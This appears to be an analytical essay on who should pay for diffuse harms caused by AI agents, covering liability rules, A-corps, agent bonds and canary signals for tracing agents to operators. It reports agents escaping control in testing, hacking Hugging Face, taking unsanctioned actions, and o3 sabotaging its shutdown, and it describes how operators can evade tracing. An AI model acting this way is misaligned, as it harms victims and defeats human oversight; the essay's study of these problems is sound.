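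Haykel gives three reasons why a fund might fail. Nobody has the data to set the contributions. If membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave to avoid subsidising the rest. And a developer has less reason to prevent harm if all the members pay for it. Varying each company's contribution with its record would help with the last two problems, but only if the fund could link losses to companies, which it was meant to avoid having to do.

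The American oil spill fund offers a compromise. It can pay victims at once when the polluter cannot or will not, and then pursue the polluter for the money. A similar fund for harms caused by AI agents could repay 5,000 pensioners and bring one large claim against a vendor, with far better lawyers than any one pensioner could hire for $2,000.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to make software developers strictly liable, but only for certain losses. Its new Product Liability Directive extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive treats AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes, and covers software that customers use over the internet, according to Pliauskaite's *EU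 Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024). Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

The directive gives a right to compensation for "only the following types of damage": death or personal injury, damage to or destruction of property, and destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Only human beings can claim, and they cannot claim for property or data that they use for professional purposes.

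Money lost to fraud therefore does not qualify by itself. The pensioner's $2,000 went into somebody else's account, and nothing she owns is damaged. The directive's preamble names pure economic loss as damage that does not trigger liability on its own. If the agent had injured her and she had lost income as a result, she could claim that income.

Distress from harassment qualifies only if it amounts to a medically recognised condition. Forty messages that frightened the nurse for a week would not be enough, but a diagnosed anxiety disorder might be. An agent that wiped someone's family photographs would be a much easier case. So the new law covers some of the accidents in *Agents of Chaos* better than it covers fraud or harassment, and it does not cover a company like PocketOS that loses business data.

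The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have given people who sued over somebody's fault access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the harm. It was not limited to the losses listed in the product directive, so it might have helped some fraud victims. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The pensioner's claim would now depend mainly on her country's law.

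### Several agents behind one loss

Even a generous rule about damage doesn't settle which company pays when several companies' agents were involved. *Acting with AI* (2026) predicts that courts will struggle with the long, branching and partly hidden chains of causes that agents create. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes one company's agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls a third's, in a combination no human chose. California's AB 316 stops each company from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it does not determine how much each one pays.

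One traditional answer is joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any of the companies responsible. Suppose one vendor's agent sends the pensioner a misleading estimate and another vendor's agent pays it for her, causing a loss of $2,000. A court puts 60 percent of the fault on the first vendor, which is bankrupt, and 40 percent on the second. If each vendor owed only its own share, she would recover $800. Under joint and several liability, she could collect all $2,000 from the second vendor, which would then have to try to recover $1,200 from the first.

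The rule protects victims well, but it depends on evidence that each company contributed. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log at every handover between agents, with a verifiable identity for each agent. She also suggests presuming that the main responsibility lies with the developer of the agent that coordinated the others. This would give that developer a reason to choose its partners carefully and keep records.

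### Market-share liability

Joint and several liability doesn't fit cases where a single vendor's agent caused each loss but nobody knows whose agent it was. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she couldn't identify the maker of her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

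Suppose AI agents send false bills to 5,000 pensioners, who lose $2,000 each, or $10 million in total. Nobody can trace the bills to a particular vendor. Three vendors, A, B and C, account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of use, so under the *Sindell* approach they would pay $5 million, $3 million and $2 million.

Dividing liability by market share was roughly fair for DES, because one company's pill was as dangerous as another's. But AI agents differ in how often they misbehave. In AISI's hacking test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If vendor C's agents send false bills at six times the rate of the other vendors' agents, each vendor's market share will be very different from its share of the harm.

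| Vendor | Share of use | Relative rate of false bills | Payment by market share | Harm actually caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| B | 30% | 1 | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| C | 20% | 6 | $2 million | $6 million |

This division of the loss also gives C too little incentive to improve its agents. If C brought its rate down to that of its competitors, the total loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million, and C's 20 percent share from $2 million to $1 million. C would therefore refuse any repair that cost more than $1 million, even though the repair would save the victims $5 million. A court could adjust the shares using tests of each vendor's agents, but vendors would then have a reason to make their agents perform well in the tests rather than in use.

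The analogy also fails on causation. DES harmed patients who took it as directed, while a false bill may depend on a fraudulent customer. The plaintiff in Sindell blamed a particular drug, but a false bill might come from a person with a word processor or a model running on a private computer. If such senders caused $3 million of the losses, the three vendors would be paying $3 million for harm that none of them had caused.

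### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can avoid some of these problems by suing on behalf of the public. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over incidents including its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

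The state relies on its unfair competition law, which also covers deceptive business practices, and on the doctrine of public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as clean water or, in this case, safe computer networks. Bonta does not have to find each victim or prove what each one lost, which makes public nuisance attractive in cases of diffuse harm. However, courts have disagreed about how far to extend it beyond its original uses, such as blocked roads and foul smells.

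Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from the risky ones. Bonta also seeks civil penalties and argues in the complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is close to Weil's argument about outsiders.

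OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since the incident and to stronger safeguards. The reply is partly reasonable as a complaint about fairness, but it is weaker as a defence because a whole industry can be careless. If every developer has the same problem, that is a reason for a rule that covers them all.

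The allegations remain unproved. Even if Bonta wins, the case will do little to settle what developers owe for their customers' agents, because OpenAI trained these models, ran them and set their tasks, making it developer, vendor and operator. In June, Florida's attorney general brought a suit over ChatGPT, a product in public use (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). That suit may come closer to the question.

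### Insurers step back

Weil's plan depends on insurers being willing to cover AI, but some have been looking for ways to avoid it. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

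The exclusions apply only where an insurer adds them to a policy. If the meal-box company's policy had one, the company could have to pay the damages itself if its agent defamed a customer. The exclusions make less difference to coverage for money lost to false bills, since general liability policies rarely covered purely financial losses anyway.

An operator without insurance has more reason to be careful. But a small firm may be unable to pay, and then a victim who wins a judgment against it collects nothing. That strengthens the case for holding the vendor liable, since the vendor is more likely to have the money. A lack of available insurance also makes Weil's compulsory insurance harder to introduce, because a developer that could find no insurer would have to stop releasing models, however safe they were.

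### Misuse, open models and useful products

The most common objection is that developers shouldn't pay for other people's crimes. OpenAI made this argument after a woman sued it over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI said it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Andrew Ferguson based his dissent over Rytr's fake reviews on a similar worry about blaming toolmakers.

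The objection is strong for a customer's first false bill, which may look like any other invoice in the vendor's logs. By the ten-thousandth, after a hundred victims have complained, the vendor has had many chances to close the account. A fair rule could make vendors strictly liable for faults in their agents, but liable for customers' frauds only once they had reason to know of them. Vendors might then avoid finding out, so the rule would also have to require them to accept and investigate complaints.

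Freely downloadable models are a harder case. Once a developer has published a model, it can't monitor how people use it, repair the copies or cut off a fraudster, so it is the least-cost avoider only when deciding whether to publish. Strict liability for that decision might stop the release of dangerous models, but also of useful ones, because the developer earns little or nothing from each copy and could owe damages for all of them. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for the product. This division seems reasonable, though it leaves only the operator to pursue when someone runs a free model with free software such as OpenClaw.

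Another objection is that liability could burden useful products. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying strict liability to all AI, and the legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, a negligence standard for companies that develop and release the most versatile models. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers will still have strong reasons to build it after paying for the harm. He compares this to charging a steelworks for its pollution.

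The rented agent's threats do $200,000 of harm over two million cancellations, so strict liability would add ten cents to the cost of each cancellation. If the firms wouldn't pay that, the agent probably wasn't worth the harm it did.

That reasoning works less well when outsiders also benefit. An agent that reports fraudulent bills to banks protects thousands of people who never paid for it. Under strict liability, its vendor would have to pay for every honest business the agent wrongly reported, but would earn nothing for protecting those people. Under negligence, a careful vendor could afford to keep the agent running.

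## The view that agents should answer for themselves

On every view so far, a person or a company pays. A more radical proposal would let victims sue the agent itself and take money it controls, which would give the agent a reason to behave. The fullest case for this is *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Their argument assumes only that agents pursue goals and change how they pursue them when one way becomes too costly, not that agents are conscious.

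An agent has to be defined before anyone can sue it. The article opens with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets the Claude app speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult a service built on GPT-7, and a group of small, cheap Qwen agents examines nearby routers. Amazon's Alexa, which runs the home's devices, works with them and reports after twenty minutes that the connection can be 60 percent better.

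Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using default passwords to get onto other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents shut down long ago. A mapping service they consulted claims that its AIs only pass on what users supply. Something that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the routes, but nobody admits running it.

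It isn't clear how many agents took part. The eighteen Claudes might be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. Counting by model would separate Claude from GPT even though they worked as a team. An agent can also last for years while its memory, instructions and underlying model change piece by piece. Nobody can yet settle these questions by inspecting a model to find its goals.

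### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib divide the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each act to a human, much as identity binding does. Thick identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, whatever mixture of models and copies it consists of.

Proponents of this view think thin identity is not enough, partly because the human behind an agent may be abroad, dead or penniless. Their main reason is that even a careful human often can't prevent the harm. They argue that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, a law that could punish only Wal-Mart would be perverse, because the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped it. An agent's goals come from its training, its developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, so no human knows them exactly. Watching its every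 decision would cost more than the agent saves. The meal-box company had this problem, as its agent still threatened 100 people a year despite the company's care.

The comparison leaves out that the employee has a life outside Wal-Mart that prison would take away, while today's agents own nothing that a court could take.

A penalty also has to fall on the right agent or group of agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law should treat the selfish twins as two agents and the devoted twins as one. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair.

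### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Current company law often prevents this. Delaware, for instance, requires directors to be human, although Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations governed by software.

Suppose the firm that collects unpaid bills had to use an A-corp. It would enter the A-corp in a public register, name itself as the owner and pay in $30,000. The money would belong to the A-corp, which could make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The firm would give one AI agent, the manager, a secret digital key for signing anything on the A-corp's behalf. The manager could also issue more limited credentials to other agents. One might be allowed to read customer records but not change them, another to send bills of up to $2,000 until Friday, and another to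 spend up to $100 on postage. Anyone dealing with these agents could check their credentials against the register, and a payment over the limit would fail.

If the pensioner received a false bill, its signature would lead back through the credentials to the A-corp and then to the firm. She could sue the A-corp without knowing how many agents had worked on the bill. The law would treat any bill signed with a valid credential as sent by the A-corp, and would recognise no separate agent inside it. The A-corp therefore couldn't escape liability as an employer sometimes can, by showing that an employee acted outside the job.

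This protects the pensioner only if the agent that bills her must belong to an A-corp. A bank can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but she never chose to deal with one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore want the law eventually to require A-corps for agents that act in public, and to require businesses to check their credentials. A register of agents and their owners could achieve much of this, but an A-corp also has property that a court can take away.

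### Would an A-corp respond to penalties?

Almost any goal requires money and computing power. If agents can hold these only through an A-corp, a court that takes the A-corp's money makes the agents' goals harder to reach. The manager therefore has a reason to avoid lawsuits and to give wide powers only to agents that share its goals. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of a Claude that is booking a flight to Istanbul and wants help from another Claude that has been told to book a flight to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport but not give it access to the money.

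Some managers will choose agents with clashing goals. Those agents will race to spend the A-corp's money, and when it runs out, neither can buy the computing power it needs to run. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose agents have compatible goals. Competition would produce thick identity without anyone having to identify each agent's goals.

The argument about resources is convincing for agents with long-term goals, but many agents have short-term goals. If an agent's task is to collect as much as possible by Friday, it loses nothing when a court empties the A-corp's account two years later. The A-corp may still exist then, but different agents may be running it.

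Agents also seem unlikely to depend on A-corps for their resources. Banks and large cloud companies could refuse unregistered agents, but a model on somebody's laptop already has the computing power it needs. Owners, rather than courts, could decide how much an agent has to lose. They could refill the account after every fine, or take out the profits and close the A-corp, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge in a footnote.

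Competition favours A-corps that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law. If an A-corp takes $2,000 from each of 100 customers through false bills and only one recovers her money, it keeps $198,000 and can outgrow its honest rivals. Human firms face the same competition, and some of the survivors cheat their customers. Coherent goals make an A-corp easier to deter, but they also make a dishonest one more effective.

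Desai and Riedl doubted that the threat of a lawsuit deters software. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents already adapt to obstacles and costs. Their online simulation lets readers change the legal consequences and see whether a model's choices change. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models acted against threats to their continued operation. An older OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a warning that no other copy existed.

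It is harder for an agent to weigh a fine in the middle of a long task. In the study for AISI, Mythos 5 attacked even though it could say, when asked, that attacking was harmful, but an explicit instruction usually stopped it. The study included no threat of a penalty, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that an instruction can restrain an agent more effectively than its own knowledge that an act is wrong. An operator can give such an instruction without setting up an A-corp.

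Penalties could still work through the owners, who would stop using models that kept losing them money. That would be useful, but it relies on human incentives, and thin identity is enough to make use of those.

### Responsibility laundering

Responsibility laundering means using an agent's separate legal status to protect the people behind it. Air Canada tried a similar argument about its chatbot. California has since banned that argument, but a law creating A-corps could restore some of that protection.

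The danger comes from limited liability, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib favour as the starting point. Owners would normally lose only what they had put in. Suppose the A-corp with $30,000 sends false bills to 5,000 pensioners, who lose $2,000 each. They are owed $10 million, but if the $30,000 is all the A-corp has left, each gets $6.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented would deter nobody, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. They also point out that courts can already make owners pay if they gave the company too little money, mixed its money with their own or used the company to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the false bills would be personally liable. The three would accept wider liability, even unlimited liability, if experience showed a need for it.

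These exceptions suit a large creditor better than a pensioner, who won't pay a lawyer to argue that $30,000 was too little capital. Diffuse harm needs a simpler rule, such as compulsory insurance that grows with the number of people an A-corp contacts, or unlimited liability from the start. An owner who couldn't have prevented a particular threat could still have decided not to use the agent. As Weil argues about developers, someone who has to pay for all the harm must consider that choice too.

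According to *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because such companies would mostly be useful for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. An A-corp would give a fraudster's agents a bank account and make them look respectable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that every A-corp would have a named human owner, and that governments could deny unregistered companies access to American markets and computing power.

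That is a good reply to the fear of companies with no owner, but it works less well against false owners, since a fraudster could pay someone else to register as the owner of fifty A-corps. Checks on owners would help, as would a limit on how many A-corps one person may own without a good reason. With strict registration, the proposal would probably make crime by agents easier to investigate, but if registration were cheap and careless, it would probably make such crime easier to commit.

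A-corps might also grow rich and leave humans with little economic power. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that even without A-corps, someone will receive the profits of automation, perhaps a few AI companies. They add that governments can tax A-corps and voters can restrict them, but this assumes that voters keep control of governments as A-corps run more of the economy.

### Bonds posted by agents

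An agent could also put down a deposit without becoming a company. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) compares three ways to pay for harm by agents. The human sponsor could be fully liable, the agent could carry insurance, or the agent could post cryptocurrency as a bond that it forfeits if it causes damage. An agent with a worse record would post a larger bond. Xu recommends starting with the sponsor's liability and gradually moving towards insurance and bonds.

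Xu also writes that nobody can meaningfully fine an agent, which seems to conflict with the idea that a bond would make dangerous behaviour too expensive. But a bond can compensate victims even if it deters no agent, because the money is set aside before the harm happens.

Bonds would suit some losses too small for any court to hear. The nineteen shops that held chairs for the village school lost $114 between them. If the agent had posted a $200 bond, software could have paid each shop as soon as its reservation lapsed. This works because software can detect a lapsed reservation. False bills and threatening messages are harder to detect, and Xu lists verifying events outside the blockchain as an unsolved problem.

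Bonds are a poor answer to one agent that harms many people. If each pensioner lost $2,000, a $5,000 bond would fully repay only two of them. A bond large enough for the worst case would exclude most small businesses, so insurance would have to cover the remaining losses. Xu suggests that agents without money could stake their reputation, but that would not compensate the people harmed. A human would usually supply the first deposit, and if the bond replaced the sponsor's liability, it would cap what the sponsor could lose.

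Ancient Rome had a similar arrangement. A slave owner could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the fund. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose a "digital peculium" for agents, made up of registered capital or insurance.

### Personhood as a bundle of duties

The digital peculium is part of a broader theory by Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because doing so is useful, not as a fact about an entity's nature. Societies can split up the bundle, so an agent might be able to make contracts and face penalties without having a vote or any claim to welfare. The bundle also needs an "address", a stable name or credential through which others can find the agent and penalise it.

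The main precedent for this view is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. Nobody thinks the ship is to blame, but the court can reach it in the harbour even if its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues want a similar remedy for agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor wouldn't solve this problem, because sponsors also die or disappear.

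A ship is valuable and cannot be copied, but an agent could clone itself and carry on under new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and consider two kinds of register. One would treat each agent as an individual with a lasting identity and money at stake. The other would define an agent by its relationships, including its supervisor, its organisation and the agent that created it. When an agent did harm, its supervisor could face a milder penalty, and later agents from the same creator would face closer scrutiny.

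The register of relationships looks more useful for diffuse harm. For the agent that a thousand firms rent, individual records would show 100 minor offences, while a shared record would link them to the product. A shared record could be unfair to a well-run copy if other copies misbehaved, though a vendor could restore its reputation by finding and fixing the fault.

Ownerless agents are a small part of the problem for now. The agents in the cases described earlier had operators, even when nobody could identify them. An agent whose owner has died still has to buy computing power from a company that can switch it off. Limited personhood is therefore a sensible fallback for agents that nobody claims, as long as any human who can be found remains responsible.

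### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some groups of humans and AI agents make it mathematically impossible to divide responsibility properly among their members. They set four conditions for a proper division:

- Nobody bears responsibility for a type of outcome without having had some causal effect on it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability of that outcome, given what that member did and knew.
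- At least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- The shares add up to 100 percent.

Their measure of autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which are how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.9 has a combined autonomy of 0.72. The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent, such as a human trader and a trading agent that react to each other. It uses the lowest combined autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop.

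If the smallest loop has *n* members, the threshold, or "Accountability Horizon", is 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.667 for three members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that when the lowest autonomy of any member is *a*, no member can foresee some outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*. At an autonomy of 0.7, each of the three members can therefore bear at most 30 percent of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 90 percent, which leaves at least 10 percent to nobody. More audits or oversight wouldn't help unless they reduced the agents' autonomy, for instance by making the agents' beliefs easier to predict.

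The paper works through three invented examples, then raises the autonomy in one of them.

| Example | Threshold | Lowest autonomy | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital decisions | 0.667 | 0.175 | None |
| Financial trading | 0.667 | 0.621 | None |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 0.667 | 0.700 | 10% |
| Elected officials using AI drafts | None, as there is no loop | Not relevant | None |

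The impossibility result does not apply to any of the three original examples. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found the predicted threshold every time. As they acknowledge, this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real groups, in which nobody has measured these kinds of autonomy.

If the limit on foresight holds, the rest of the proof is simple arithmetic. But the limit is questionable, because an outcome can be very likely even when the agents are unpredictable. A firm whose agent sends ten thousand unread bills can be almost certain that some will be false. An appendix to the paper includes the outcome's ordinary probability in a related formula, but the main result leaves it out. The theorem therefore seems to need the further condition that the outcome was unlikely to begin with.

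The proof also requires that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. In most real groups, a vendor could have changed the agents' settings, or an operator could have decided not to start them. The model assumes fixed connections between members and reactions that settle into a single stable pattern. But real agents start helpers as they work, and a market doesn't settle down when agents drive each other into a panic. Many frauds also contain no feedback loop with a human.

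Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem applies only to rules that limit each member's share to what that member could foresee. Strict liability, vicarious liability, and joint and several liability have no such limit.

The theorem also doesn't support making individual agents answerable. In the model, AI agents can already bear part of the responsibility, and some is still left unassigned. Treating the whole group as one party would remove the problem, and Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. An A-corp could be such a party, but so could an ordinary company that owned all the agents. If the agents had unrelated owners, a court could hold those owners jointly and severally liable, provided someone could find at least one of them.

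## Can a harm be traced to the person behind the agent?

All four views require someone to trace a harmful act to a party that can answer for it, but they differ on how far back to trace it. Identifying the vendor is enough for someone who wants vendors to pay, but a prosecutor who wants to charge a fraudster needs the fraudster's name.

Tracing a harm is difficult when the operator is unnamed, as with the pensioner's bill and the attack on Scott Shambaugh. A company that acts in its own name, as the meal-box company did, doesn't need to be traced.

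### The attribution gap

Suppose the pensioner takes the false bill to the police. She can show them what the agent sent and when. A vendor has a log of the model's work on that bill, filed under a customer's account, but the police don't know which vendor to ask. The vendor can't connect the log to the harm alone either, because it sees only the text that goes into and out of its model, not what the agent does with it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call the task of linking an agent's act to the account behind it "agent attribution". Hugging Face had this problem in July, when the traffic from the attack on it did not itself identify OpenAI.

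Ordinary detective work tends not to identify the operator. An internet address usually leads to a hosting company, and an email account may be disposable. The rhythm and vocabulary of the messages may show that a machine wrote them, but not who was running it. Some developers add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their models' text, but at best this identifies the model, which may have millions of users. A court can order a vendor to open its records, but only after somebody has identified the vendor and roughly which records are relevant.

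One shortcut would be to search every vendor's logs for the text of the bill, which might work against a careless operator. But if the bill was built from a template, the model may have written hardly any of it. The same wording may also appear in thousands of logs, and a victim contacted by phone has no text to search for.

### A signal for the agent to read

Chocron and colleagues propose sending something in from the outside. An agent passes what it reads to its model, so a distinctive phrase in a message to the agent should turn up in the vendor's log. They call such a signal a "canary". Suppose a police fraud unit takes over the pensioner's correspondence with the billing agent:

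1. The unit judges from her report whether the operator is likely to be hiding. It then writes a reply that contains a suitable signal, such as an invented reference number, and notes the time, say 10:42 on Tuesday.
2. It asks every vendor in the scheme to look for the signal, because it doesn't know whose model the agent uses.
3. Each vendor searches only the sessions that were active around 10:42. A session is one run of exchanges between an agent and the model.
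4. A vendor that finds the signal has found the account. It can warn the customer or suspend the account itself, or it can give the customer's details to the police where the law allows.

When investigators can't write to the agent, they have to guess where it will go next and leave the signal there, for example in a web page, with an alert that records when the agent opens it. This should be fairly easy for an agent that keeps returning to the same victim, and much harder for one that picks its targets unpredictably. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully tested this method.

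The method can't trace an interaction that has already ended. If the agent took the pensioner's $2,000 and never contacted her again, the police have no further exchange in which to place a signal. This limitation matters less when the harm is widespread, because an operator who has cheated 5,000 people is probably about to cheat more, and an investigator can pose as the next victim. Finding the account that way would not prove who sent the earlier bills, but the police would know whose records to examine.

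### Why several common signals make a rare one

The invented reference number is a lexical signal, an exact string that the vendor can find with a plain text search. It works well as long as the text reaches the model unchanged. A semantic signal is a meaning or manner, such as a topic, a tone or a habit of answering one question with another. It can survive rewording, but to find it the vendor needs a classifier, a small model trained to recognise such patterns.

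A single semantic signal, such as an angry tone, is nearly useless because many innocent people also write that way. The investigator therefore uses several at once. If the message contains *k* signals, the vendor counts any session with at least *m* of them as a match.

Suppose the unit's reply contains five signals: the writer mentions a hip operation, complains about the post, asks the same thing twice, uses very formal English and wants to pay by cheque. If each signal appears by chance in one session in ten, independently of the others, all five will appear together in only one session in 100,000. But if the classifier spots each signal in the right session only nine times out of ten, it will spot all five just 59 percent of the time. Requiring fewer matches makes the vendor more likely to find the right session, but it also produces more false matches.

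| Signals required | Chance of finding the right session | Expected false matches in 100,000 other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 46 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 856 |

Signals that tend to go together produce more false matches than the table suggests. For example, people who write formally may also prefer cheques. An investigator should therefore choose unrelated signals.

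### Results on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of agent. For communication agents, they had a language model write chats and forum threads in 42 scenarios, half harmless (such as customer support) and half malicious (such as scams and harassment). For web agents, they put signals into 10,000 web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For hacking agents, they built 15 practice websites, each with a security flaw and a hidden piece of data, and had an agent try to break in.

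In conversations that nobody had altered, the search for lexical signals found practically every marked conversation and almost no others. On web pages, the results depended on where the signal was, since many agents clean up a page before the model reads it. Signals in the visible text survived best.

The next table shows results for semantic signals when the operator did not try to avoid them. A false match is an unmarked session that met the rule.

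| Setting | Rule | Marked sessions found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | About 1% |
| Forum threads | About 13 of 20 | About 73% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | None in about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 5 of 7 | 100% | 3.8% |

Forum threads were harder because they contain more text, so innocent threads match more signals by accident. The investigator sent only six messages in each chat, and fitting twenty signals into six messages would be hard in a real conversation. A larger experiment, with 180,000 marked conversations and as many unmarked ones, used between three and nine signals. When the rule required few matches, it also caught nearly every marked conversation. The result for the hacking exercises is probably slightly too good because, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing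 how each setting performed.

A large vendor might have 100,000 sessions active around 10:42. With a false-match rate of 1 percent, the rule would flag about 1,000 unrelated sessions along with the right one. Even the result for web pages, no false matches in about 7,000, is compatible with a true rate of 0.04 percent, or 40 sessions in 100,000. Chocron and colleagues expect some false matches. They want the vendor to rank the candidates and have staff review a short list, and they don't intend a match to trigger any automatic penalty.

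Investigators could also write to the agent again with a new set of signals. If the errors were independent, a second exchange would cut 1,000 false matches to ten, and a third would probably leave only the right session. In practice, the number would fall more slowly, because a conversation that has matched once by accident is more likely to match again. But investigators could repeat the exchange as many times as they need, as long as the agent keeps answering.

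The amount of computation needed for searching looks manageable. It depends on how many sessions are active in the time window, not on the size of the whole log, and the vendor can split the work among many computers. Vendors already store text as tokens, the numbered fragments of words that models read, and searching those was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter. Semantic signals require more resources because the vendor has to keep the classifier's inputs available throughout the window. The speed test covered at most 13,000 sessions, so a large vendor would have to extrapolate far beyond the tested range.

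Some operators will try not to be found. When Chocron and colleagues simulated this, detection fell, slightly in some tests and badly in others. Signals tied to information the agent needed for its task weakened least, and the agents often did worse at the task. Worse performance should discourage an operator with one valuable target, but it will matter less to someone who sends a million false bills and needs only some of them to succeed.

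### Accounts that lead to the wrong person, or to nobody

A match identifies an account, and the person behind the harm may be someone else. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that when Anthropic explained in September 2026 why it had wanted to keep customers' data, it said some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. Tracing such an agent would lead the police to the company whose credentials were stolen. An account may also belong to a business that builds agents for others. A thousand firms rent the agent that threatened 100 people, and if its maker buys the underlying model from another company, a signal would lead first to the maker, which would then have to search its own records for the firm that was using the agent.

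Investigators have to ask every vendor, and may have to try more than once, because an operator can switch between several companies' models, as the Matplotlib operator did. If only some vendors join the scheme, operators who want to hide will prefer the others.

When the model runs on the operator's own computer, no vendor has a log, so the method fails. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated attackers often accept the risk of using a vendor, because the most capable models run on vendors' computers. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. The method also covers freely downloadable models when the operator rents them from a hosting company, as many people do to avoid the expense of running their own.

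This argument is stronger for hacking than for most diffuse harm. Breaking into a government network requires a very capable model, but a small free one can write a convincing false bill. Operators who want to commit petty fraud at scale therefore need a vendor least, and tracing could push more of them to run models on private computers.

### How long the logs last

Even when the person behind an agent is a vendor's customer, the vendor may no longer have a log. Anthropic normally deletes the text that business customers send and receive through its API within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If its filters flag a chat as a violation of its rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default.

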